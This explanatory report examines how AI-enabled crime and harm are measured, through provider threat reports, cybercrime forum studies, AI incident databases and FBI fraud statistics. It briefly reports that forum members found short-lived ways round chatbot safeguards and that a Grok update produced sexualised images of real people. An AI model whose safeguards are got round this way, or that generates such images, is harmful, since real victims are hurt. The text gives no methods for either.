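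Anthropic has since updated its detection to look for the techniques that high-risk users favour, so its next set of bans will probably contain more high-risk accounts whether or not attackers change what they do. The company could check whether attackers have changed by running the same version of its detector on conversations from both years, if it still has the old ones.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

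Each company decides what to disclose beyond what the law requires. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to report malicious use and hopes that other developers will learn to recognise the same patterns. Companies also have commercial motives. Google publishes its threat reports on a page where it invites readers to request a demonstration of its security products. Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon".

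An AI company has more mixed incentives than a security company. A report about a sophisticated attack makes the model look powerful and the investigators look competent, but it also shows regulators and customers that the safeguards failed. Publishing details could help attackers avoid detection, which is a good reason to withhold some of them, but the company can also use that reason to withhold details that would embarrass it.

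These incentives affect how much weight to give claims that nobody else can check, though they don't make the cases false. For example, Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or the company may have missed their activity.

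### What criminals write on forums

Forum posts are a useful comparison because AI companies control neither the posts nor what researchers publish about them. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, has the largest collection. It contains more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025, *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*).

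Hughes and colleagues used this collection for their sceptical study but read only a small part of it. Digital Watch described the study as an analysis of more than 100 million posts, which was the size of the whole collection. A search for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model" found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The researchers selected 3,203 of these for close analysis, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

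They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed cybercrime. Experienced programmers used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines before. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't spot mistakes in the chatbots' code and could already get ready-made attack scripts easily. The people behind one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

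AI made more difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. The researchers also found that mainstream chatbots' safeguards caused real trouble for forum members. By late 2024, ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most.

The researchers later extended the data to July 2026. From January, many forum members adopted Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did, but they still used it mostly for general software work. The study's main advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

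The study also shows how the method of selecting cases can mislead. The researchers chose some threads at random and others with a language model told to look for AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80 per cent of the threads the model picked were relevant. But on their own, these threads would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they left out uses of AI that the random samples showed to be far more common. A provider's detector has the same limitation, since it mostly finds the kinds of misuse its designers had in mind.

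The study's monthly counts of new AI threads are probably a good deal too low. Software sorted the threads into topics, and the AI topics together never had more than 100 new threads a month. But when the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI, they found that the software had assigned no topic to 44 per cent of the threads.

A separate study of Dread, a dark-web forum, also found little discussion of AI. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30 per cent, contained any of the AI terms on their list. The share was 1.04 per cent in the hacking community and 0.04 per cent in the money-laundering community.

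Sundriyal and colleagues nevertheless describe AI as "rapidly but unevenly absorbed", partly because monthly mentions rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. Some of that rise was inevitable, since "ChatGPT" was the most common match and their list included many other products that didn't exist before the release. The 0.30 per cent figure also understates recent interest, because the total includes almost five years of earlier posts. But even if only a third of the posts were written after the release, the share since then would be about 0.8 per cent.

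Neither study measures the share of crimes that involve AI. A person can mention a chatbot without using it for crime, or use one to write scam emails without mentioning it. Both studies also miss private groups and any methods that criminals keep to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a technique works, people usually start selling tools and guides for it, and they found no such market for AI-based hacking. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it would have been ten years ago, because activity on cybercrime forums has declined and some of it has moved to chat services such as Telegram and Discord, according to Pankow and colleagues.

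The forum evidence conflicts with the providers' reports most directly over skill. Anthropic claims that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals, while Hughes and colleagues found that beginners still struggled. The findings differ partly because Anthropic selected its most striking cases, while forums attract many beginners. The forum study is the better guide to the typical small-time offender, at least up to July 2026. The providers' cases are more informative about more capable groups, although nobody knows how many similar cases the providers missed.

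## Counting AI incidents from public databases

AI companies choose which cases of misuse to publish. Public incident databases rely on published reports, so they don't need the companies' cooperation, and they also cover accidents and errors. One database counted 362 incidents for 2025, while another had counted about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026. The totals differ mostly because the databases work differently, and neither is an estimate of how often AI causes harm.

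### How one scandal enters the databases

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let people make sexualised images of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot in response.

The scandal is Incident 1329 in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. If it does, the editor adds it to an existing incident or gives the event a new number. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors.

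The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that relies on software instead. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. One language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them get a different label from the event, the event's label changes. Finally, another model writes a summary of the event and compares it with the ten most similar existing entries to check for duplicates.

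The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds new articles to an entry for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". On 1 December 2026, for example, the monitor listed a lawsuit by New Mexico over Grok's sexual images as a separate incident, almost a year after the scandal began.

Two other sources often appear alongside these. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also takes public submissions and has editors review them. Its scope is wider, including disputes and automated systems that some people wouldn't call AI. The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database under five classification schemes, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The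 tracker and the database rest on the same articles, so finding the same trend in both isn't independent confirmation.

### Where 362 and 17,600 come from

The figure of 362 comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which used the AI Incident Database. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports it along with 233 for 2024. Voice&Data (2026) reported another analysis of the same database, which found 346 incidents for 2025.

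Both could have been correct when the analysts counted. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for past years change because editors keep adding older events. At least 37 of the incidents added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025. They were probably added too late for Stanford's count. If so, the total for 2025 had reached about 400 by the end of July.

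The larger figure matches the monitor's own website. In mid-September 2026, when the newest entry was from 14 September, the OECD gave a total of about 17,629. But when the newest entry was from 16 September, the OECD gave about 17,048. The software or staff may have merged duplicates or removed mistakes in between. By early December the total was about 19,565, which implies 25 to 33 new entries a day, depending on which September figure is the starting point. (The methodology page gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another, and the totals support the higher number.)

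The two figures differ almost fiftyfold, partly because only one of them is limited to a single year. In mid-November 2026, the newest incident in the AI Incident Database was number 1828 and the OECD's total was roughly 19,000, so the difference over all years is about tenfold.

Hazards account for a large part of the remaining difference. Of 34 recent entries on the monitor's website, half from mid-September and half from early December, 17 were hazards. Many of these were only warnings, such as Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction, or Denmark's central bank describing the risk of cyberattacks. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms but wouldn't normally count a general warning as one. If half of all the OECD's entries were hazards, the OECD would have about five times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but 34 entries from a few days are too few to establish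 the share.

The monitor also splits some events into separate entries. It lists two hazards dated 12 September for what looks like the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. The remaining difference probably comes from how many articles each project can process. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) says the AI Incident Database has worked on a "tight budget". Its editors can't read anywhere near 150,000 articles a day.

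Because the software processes so much material, even a low error rate can add many false entries. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the roughly 970 irrelevant AI events it processes each day, it would add about ten, or a third of the daily total. Some of its labels are doubtful. When researchers showed that AI tools could match voters in Georgia to their ballots, the software labelled this an incident, although they had only demonstrated a flaw. Other labels follow from the OECD's definitions. The monitor lists an AI-assisted attack on two Greek ministries as a hazard because defenders stopped it, but it could be an incident in the AI Incident Database. Experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

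### What makes the counts rise and fall

Journalists prefer to cover surprising or controversial events, so these events are overrepresented in the databases. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

Language also affects which incidents are recorded. Richards and colleagues found that the database's reports were almost exclusively in English. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton (2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) searched the local press and worked backwards. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Many other countries probably have similar incidents that no editor has searched for, since it is very unlikely that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happened in Kosovo.

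Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the database's overall growth. Editors added 101 incidents between August and October 2025, or about 34 a month, according to Atherton. From August to mid-November 2026 they added about 210, or about 60 a month. More harm, more news coverage and more editing could all have contributed to the increase.

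Editorial effort can also fall. The database took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a limitation in data collection, not to fewer incidents. People often measure growth from that year. Booth, for example, writes that reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. If the editors missed a third of the cases they would normally have found in 2022, the true rise in reported cases was a little over fivefold. The editors may have added some of the missing cases since, but starting the trend in 2021 or 2023 would avoid the problem.

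Reporting lag makes the latest months look quieter than they were. Of the 108 incidents added to the database in the batch that Atherton described for November 2025 to January 2026, 45 had happened before November. Twelve were from before 2025, including the use of deepfake videos in Delhi's 2020 election.

Statisticians correct for lag by nowcasting, or estimating the current total from the incidents recorded so far. If editors usually find 80 per cent of a year's incidents by the following April, an April count of 400 implies an eventual total of 500. McGregor (2026) called for nowcasting measures in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Nowcasting works only if the lag stays about the same, and a search like the one in Kosovo changes the lag.

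### One entry for harm of any size

Each incident adds one to the total, regardless of how much harm it caused. Incident 1256 is a set of deepfake advertisements used to cheat 5,000 Swedish investors out of 500 million kronor, and Incident 1269 is a self-driving car that reportedly ran over a cat in San Francisco. A Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims has one entry, as does a Japanese bus that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

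Sometimes the editors have no good way to divide a harm into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one per family. Many individual Tesla crashes have their own entries, but the editors have also used a single entry for an American investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, so the total isn't even a consistent count of events.

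MIT says its tracker rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm, which partly addresses this problem by letting analysts look at serious cases separately. But the ratings depend on what the articles mention, and Booth reported in January 2026 that the researchers had not yet fully validated the method. In a pilot that June, MIT compared eight language models with expert reviewers.

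In the tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Shares are less sensitive than counts to a bad year for data collection, as long as the editors missed all kinds of incident equally, but they still cover only the incidents that editors found in the news.

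### Who responds to the harm

The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that companies would help explain what had gone wrong. Since 2023, the editors have tagged reports as responses when a system's developer, or the organisation using it, publicly acknowledges an incident in them. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. The editors had tagged 163 of those reports as responses, and these covered 48 incidents.

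Only five of the 163 were official statements from the organisation responsible. Some others quoted a company spokesperson whom a journalist had contacted. Many described the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers rather than a response from the organisation. Even the five official statements lacked the technical detail that another developer would need to avoid the same mistake.

Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents tagged with a response. Four-fifths of these untraceable incidents involved deepfakes. When fake nude images of pupils reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws because they have nobody to hold responsible.

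That is plausible, but 29 per cent of 48 is only 14 incidents. Timing may also explain part of the pattern. Tagging began in 2023, as deepfakes were becoming common, so the editors may have been less likely to tag responses to older incidents, such as early Tesla crashes. They did tag a few, including Microsoft's response after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016.

The lack of replies also makes attribution harder. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth, and many of the database's titles describe a video as "purportedly" AI-generated. Unless the tool's maker replies or someone runs a forensic test, the editors can only repeat the news report's claims.

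### Dividing by all AI news

The monitor's website has a chart that divides the number of incidents by the amount of AI news, which is one way to allow for growing press interest. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) also uses shares of coverage. It sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others intermittent attention.

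Using shares fixes one problem, which is that incident counts can rise just because the database picks up more AI news overall. If the news service starts following twice as many outlets, the numbers of incidents and of other AI stories should both roughly double, leaving the share about the same. The same is true if newspapers become more interested in everything about AI.

But the share also depends on how much AI news is unrelated to harm. Like a task's share of chatbot use, it can fall while the number of reported incidents rises. If stories about stock prices and new products doubled the amount of AI news, the share would fall even if reported incidents rose by 60 per cent.

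A theme's share of coverage has a similar limitation, because it can fall just because another theme's share rises. If a child safety scandal gets heavy news coverage, privacy's share will shrink even if just as many privacy violations occur and reach the news. A theme can also lose share because it has become routine. Dividing by the number of news stories also doesn't give the risk per user or per conversation, because that number doesn't measure how much people use AI.

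Counts are also hard to compare over several years because the monitor used older machine-learning methods until November 2024. The OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a change in the counts around that month may partly reflect the change in method.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have marks. An analyst can try the same with two lists of incidents:

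N = n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents on the two lists, and m is the number on both.

In a hypothetical example, one list has 360 incidents, another has 500, and 60 are on both. The second list therefore contains one in six of the incidents on the first. If it also contains one in six of all incidents, the total is six times 500, or 3,000. The two lists together contain 800 different incidents, so about 2,200 would be on neither. Chance alone could easily move the estimate of the total by 650 either way.

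The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event any more likely to be on the other. This is a poor assumption for databases that use the same news, because a famous scandal will probably be in both and an event covered only by a village newspaper may be in neither. This makes the overlap, m, too large, and because the method divides by m, its estimate is too low.

The table shows how large the error can be if the true total is 3,000 and the lists still have 360 and 500 incidents.

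| Events that can get onto the lists | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,000, with equal chances | 60 | 3,000 |
| Only the 1,000 that reach the news, with equal chances | 180 | 1,000 |
| Only those 1,000, but the 300 biggest stories have better chances | 255 | About 700 |

In the second row, the method correctly estimates the number of events in the news but leaves out the 2,000 that no journalist heard about. In the third row, the first list includes 240 of the 300 biggest stories and the second list includes 270. The lists share about 216 of these but only about 39 of the other 700, so the estimate is too low even for events in the news.

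In the extreme case, one list is a copy of the other. An analyst who compared 360 incidents in the AI Incident Database with the same 360 in MIT's tracker would find complete overlap and estimate a total of 360, even if the editors had missed other incidents.

Matching mistakes usually have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the analyst recognised only 30 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the lists used different titles and dates, the estimate would double to 6,000. Before using the OECD's data, the analyst would also have to remove the hazards and merge events that were split across entries.

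If the matching is good, the result from real databases is best read as a rough minimum for the number of incidents that reach the news. Adding AIAAIC as a third list would help show how strongly the lists depend on one another, but AIAAIC also relies mainly on the press. A list from police or hospital files would be more useful because it could include events that no journalist had covered.

### What the databases are good for

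One well-documented entry is enough to show that a kind of harm occurs. In December 2025, for example, a surveillance system at a Florida school reportedly mistook a clarinet for a gun and triggered a lockdown. Another school considering such a system can use the case to question the seller and plan how staff should check alerts, even without knowing how common false alarms are.

This is close to what the maintainers intended. Paeth and colleagues describe the aim as making similar incidents less likely. Sean McGregor, who began the project in 2018, took the idea from aviation, where investigators study each accident so that the whole industry can learn from it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that without a shared record, every product team "starts from zero".

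The database may well be the standard reference for individual cases, but it does not measure how much harm occurs. McGregor's description of it as "the world's standard measure of AI harms" is hard to reconcile with Atherton's warning about clusters, or with the other evidence that the count depends on what editors have time to find.

Even learning from individual cases is harder than in aviation, because news articles rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The researcher could identify 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published detailed reports. For most incidents, only the companies involved have such information. McGregor thinks they are reluctant to write it down because people who sue them could use it as evidence.

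## Estimating losses from AI-assisted fraud

Estimating how much money victims lose requires records from them or their banks, because incident counts don't show losses. In 2026 the United States published its first official total for AI-related losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) labelled 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints from 2025 as AI-related, or 2.2 per cent. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses, or 4.3 per cent. The FBI did not use the label in earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend.

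### How a complaint gets the AI label

Victims describe what happened to them in a free-text box on IC3's form. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, explains that the form has no fixed field for the type of crime, so analysts work out the type and the loss from the victim's account. (Bagdoyan is a director at the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

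The AI label requires only that a complaint refer to AI, so it covers several different situations. One victim may have heard a cloned voice. Another may have put money into a fake trading scheme that promised profits from AI but used only an ordinary website. A third may suspect AI because the emails were well written, and a fourth may mention asking a chatbot whether the offer was genuine. Only the first fraud is clearly AI-assisted, but the FBI's tables don't separate these complaints.

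### Why the average loss is higher

The average loss was about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. This difference doesn't measure how much AI adds to losses, because the two groups contain different mixes of fraud. Investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, made up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints and 7 per cent of all complaints. It accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are much closer, at about $14,500 and $13,100.

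| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

Within individual crime types, the average AI-related loss is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The biggest difference, for business email compromise, is based on only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could have produced it.

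An analyst can adjust for the mix of crimes by assuming that each AI-related complaint involved the average loss for its crime type. On that assumption, AI-related complaints would have averaged about $49,400. They actually averaged $59,200, compared with $26,400 for complaints in general, so the mix explains about 70 per cent of the difference. (These averages are higher than the earlier ones because the FBI's tables leave many complaints, mostly with smaller losses, without a crime type. They include about 8,900 of the AI-related ones.)

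The remaining 30 per cent could be an effect of AI, but it could also come from how people write complaints. Someone who has lost their life savings has more reason to investigate the fraud and describe it at length than someone who has lost $200, and a longer account is more likely to mention AI.

### Errors in both directions

Some victims don't realise that a fraudster used AI. The FBI contrasts the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment fraud overall, and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may well be right, but the comparison doesn't demonstrate it, because the two figures would differ even if every victim recognised AI, as long as some investment frauds didn't involve it.

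Better evidence comes from the signs that people use to recognize AI. The FBI says that in fake job interviews, the applicant's lips may not match the voice, or a cough may be out of sync with the video. Only poor fakes have these faults, so victims will probably miss more cases as the technology improves. An email written by a chatbot may contain no such signs.

Recognition may also vary with age. About 1.6 per cent of complaints from people aged 60 and over had the AI label, compared with 2.7 per cent from people aged 17 or younger. Older people may encounter less AI-assisted fraud, or they may be less likely to notice it.

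Victims can also suspect AI wrongly, and an analyst who has only the victim's account can't easily check. If half of the $893 million was lost to fraud committed without AI, and victims failed to mention AI when reporting an equal amount lost to fraud committed with it, the total would be right by accident.

Missing labels could distort the total more than wrong labels could. Removing every wrong label would lower the total by at most $893 million. But the complaints without the label contain about $20 billion in losses, so if AI played a part in 5 per cent of those losses, the missing amount would be larger than the whole published figure. The FBI's total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, even for the complaints it received. Investigators could measure both errors by examining the evidence behind a random sample of complaints with and without the label.

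### No common definition and no national estimate

The problems with the AI figure are part of a wider problem with American fraud data. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025) examined the work of 13 federal agencies on scams. Eight of them take complaints from the public, and three, the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publish annual reports on them. GAO found that the government had no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur or how much they cost.

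At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that it had received about 589,400 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The FBI's report for 2025 lists 452,868 complaints of "cyber-enabled fraud", with losses of $17.7 billion. The two categories probably cover different crimes, so these figures don't show that complaints fell by almost a quarter while losses rose by two-thirds.

GAO made 16 recommendations. The FBI agreed to lead a national strategy against scams and to explore ways of making the agencies' data more consistent, but it rejected the recommendations for a government-wide estimate and a common definition. In October 2025 it told GAO that producing estimates would take resources away from disrupting criminal networks, and that agencies such as the FTC were better placed to produce them. It also argued that the agencies work under different laws and that it can't force a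 definition on the others.

The FBI's point about who should produce the estimate is reasonable, since its main job is to catch criminals, but GAO had asked the agencies to work together. The FTC replied that it already estimates fraud losses, and the CFPB said it would wait to see what the other two did. By March 2026 all three had described plans, but according to Bagdoyan they had not said whether any of the work had started or when it might.

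### Correcting for victims who don't complain

Most victims never file a complaint, so analysts multiply reported losses to estimate the total. If 10 per cent of victims report, the multiplier is ten.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, lists published reporting rates from 2.6 to 43 per cent, which imply multipliers of 38 and 2.3. The lower rate covers only reports to government agencies, while the higher one probably includes calls to banks and customer service. A former head of IC3 estimated in 2018 that the centre heard from 10 to 12 per cent of cybercrime victims.

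The group chose 14 per cent, a figure from *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021). The report is based on a supplement to the government's crime victim survey, and about 51,200 adults completed the supplement in late 2017. Morgan estimated that 3.0 million people had lost money to fraud in the previous year and that 14 per cent of them had told the police.

But that is a share of victims, and those who went to the police had lost an average of $3,440, compared with $700 for the others. Their losses came to $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, so reports to the police covered about 45 per cent of the money lost. The table also shows what Morgan calls relationship and trust fraud, which includes romance scams and callers who pretend to be relatives.

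| What the rate measures | Share reported to police | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims, all fraud | 14 per cent | 7.1 |
| Money lost, all fraud | 45 per cent | 2.2 |
| Victims, relationship and trust fraud | 37 per cent | 2.7 |
| Money lost, relationship and trust fraud | 71 per cent | 1.4 |

### The $148 billion estimate

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America updated its estimate by multiplying the FBI's $20.877 billion by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion. It applied the same multiplier to the $893 million in AI-related losses and got $6.3 billion.

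The main flaw in the group's estimate is that it scaled up reported losses with a multiplier meant for the number of victims. The group acknowledged in its original report that people with large losses may be more likely to report them, but said that no established national estimate reliably quantifies the difference. The survey that supplied its 14 per cent figure contains such an estimate. A multiplier of 2.2 would reduce the total to about $47 billion and the AI figure to about $2 billion. For romance and similar frauds, the group estimated $6.6 billion, but a multiplier of 1.4 would give $1.3 billion.

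Those smaller figures aren't reliable either, because the survey doesn't match IC3's data well:

- Morgan's 14 per cent is for reports to the police. The survey placed IC3 in a separate group of federal consumer agencies, and only 10 per cent of victims had contacted any agency in that group. IC3 probably hears about less of the money than the police do, so its multiplier should be higher than 2.2.
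- The survey found ten or fewer victims of investment fraud, which makes up 71 per cent of AI-related losses at IC3. The average AI-related investment complaint involved about 42 times as much money as the average case that victims in the survey reported to the police.
- It left out frauds against businesses, although business email compromise alone accounted for $3 billion of IC3's losses.
- It is from 2017, and people's willingness to report online fraud may have changed since then.

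The survey may also have missed many victims. Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) Supplemental Fraud Survey*, note that its designers had expected about 12 per cent of respondents to be victims, but it found only 1.2 per cent. The gap may be due to other surveys overstating fraud by using broader definitions. Alternatively, this survey's questions may have been too narrow, or some victims may not have thought of their experience as something to mention in a crime survey. Those victims were presumably unlikely to have told the police, so the true reporting rate could be below 14 per cent.

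Some evidence supports a high multiplier. Australia's consumer regulator compares losses reported to Scamwatch, its complaint service, with losses from banks, payment platforms and surveys. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the regulator finds that Scamwatch captures less than 13 per cent of the money lost, which implies a multiplier of about eight. This multiplier is better because it is based on money, though it applies to a different country and complaint service. The FTC has also estimated that American consumers may have lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023.

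The $148 billion estimate could turn out to be about right, but the group has no good reason to treat its method as giving a minimum. Even among estimates of the share of victims who report fraud, a higher one was available. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 26 per cent of Americans who had lost money to an online scam or attack had contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would give about $80 billion. The FTC's estimate of older adults' losses in 2024 ran from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, an eightfold range that shows how little is known about unreported fraud.

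The $6.3 billion estimate for AI has further problems. The multiplier corrects only for victims who don't report, so it also multiplies any mistakes about whether AI was involved. Applying it to AI-related fraud also assumes that those victims are as likely to report as other victims. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion", but those losses are already part of the $148 billion because the AI label overlaps with the FBI's crime types.

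### Two figures from INTERPOL

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment*, from March 2026, cites an estimate that fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025. INTERPOL calls this "one estimate" and warns about under-reporting, in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The figure comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveys consumers. It covers scams in general, so it isn't an estimate of losses from AI-assisted fraud.

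The alliance's American survey shows how much a few answers can change such totals. It had 2,500 respondents, so each one represented about 107,000 of the country's 267 million adults. One person who reported losing $100,000 would add $10.7 billion to the national total. The alliance caps extreme losses, which stops one answer from dominating the result but also removes some genuine large losses. It estimated total US losses at $64.8 billion, and a different cap could have changed that figure considerably.

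INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". A comparison of average profits could give this result even if AI made no difference to them, so the figure may not measure the effect of AI.

In the invented example below, each small fraud operation takes $1 million a year and each large one takes $10 million, whether or not it uses AI. Large operations are more likely to buy AI tools, just as large legitimate firms are.

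| | Small operations | Large operations | Total takings | Average takings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI | 10 | 12 | $130 million | $5.9 million |
| Don't use AI | 90 | 3 | $120 million | $1.3 million |

The operations that use AI take 4.6 times as much on average as those that don't, although AI has added nothing to anyone's takings. To rule out size as the explanation for such a gap, researchers would have to compare operations of similar size, or compare each operation's takings before and after it started using AI. The before-and-after comparison could still mislead if operations tend to buy new tools when their takings are already growing.

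The result also depends on how researchers identify AI users. If they looked for payments to sellers of AI tools, for example, they would count a gang that used a free chatbot as a non-user. Higher profit doesn't necessarily mean higher losses for victims, because a gang that replaces its translators with a chatbot becomes more profitable even if it steals no more than before.

For these reasons, multiplying fraud losses by 4.5 is not a sound way to predict losses as more criminals adopt AI. If large operations are already the main users of AI, the figure partly reflects their size rather than the effect of AI.

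### What victim surveys and bank records add

Victim surveys find frauds that people never reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales found that, in the year to March 2019, people reported about 15 per cent of fraud incidents to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. That is close to the American rate, though it also includes offline fraud.

Surveys are much weaker on rare, expensive crimes. Morgan estimated from a handful of interviews that the country had only about 36,000 investment fraud victims. IC3 received twice that many investment complaints in 2025. A survey can therefore give a good estimate of how many people lose money to fraud but miss much of the total loss.

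Banks and other payment providers hear from more victims than the police do. In Morgan's survey, 31 per cent of victims had told their bank, card company or another payment provider, more than twice the share that had told the police. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's American survey, 82 per cent of victims said they had told a payment provider, and about 10 per cent said they had told law enforcement. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes fraud losses recorded by its members, and these records don't depend on victims filing a police complaint. They also contain the exact amount and date of each payment, which victims may misremember.

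Bank records are less complete when money leaves the banking system. If a victim moves savings to a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the currency to a fraudster, the bank may record only a transfer to the customer's own account. This gap is serious for AI-related fraud, because complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for 74 per cent of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, compared with 54 per cent of all reported losses. Banks also can't count payments that they never learn were fraudulent.

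None of these survey or bank figures separates AI-assisted fraud from other fraud. The American survey and the English figure both predate ChatGPT, and the American survey sorted frauds by what the victim hoped to get, such as a prize or a job. A bank sees the payment but usually not the call or message that led to it.

A new survey question about AI would help only with frauds where victims can notice the AI, such as a call that sounded like a particular relative or a video of a celebrity recommending an investment.

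### The loss without AI

AI-assisted losses include money that victims would have lost anyway. If a gang takes $10 million with the help of chatbots and would have taken $8 million without them, all $10 million counts as AI-assisted, but AI increased the gang's takings by only $2 million. If a rival gang would otherwise have taken half of that $2 million, victims' total losses rose by $1 million.

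The recent rise in American fraud losses is not, on its own, evidence that AI has had a large effect. According to the Consumer Federation of America, reported losses to government impersonation nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while losses to investment fraud rose by 32 per cent. Yet less than 1 per cent of the government impersonation losses carried the FBI's AI label, compared with about 7 per cent of the investment losses. If AI had caused most of the growth and the labels were accurate, losses to investment fraud should have grown faster. But the labels are too unreliable to rule out a large effect.

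A randomised experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to receive simulated scams over the following months, and send each a message written by either a chatbot or a person. If 12 in every 1,000 people responded to the chatbot's messages and 8 in every 1,000 to the human-written ones, AI would have made the messages 50 per cent more effective. But losses also depend on how many people fraudsters contact and how much each victim pays, which the experiment wouldn't measure.

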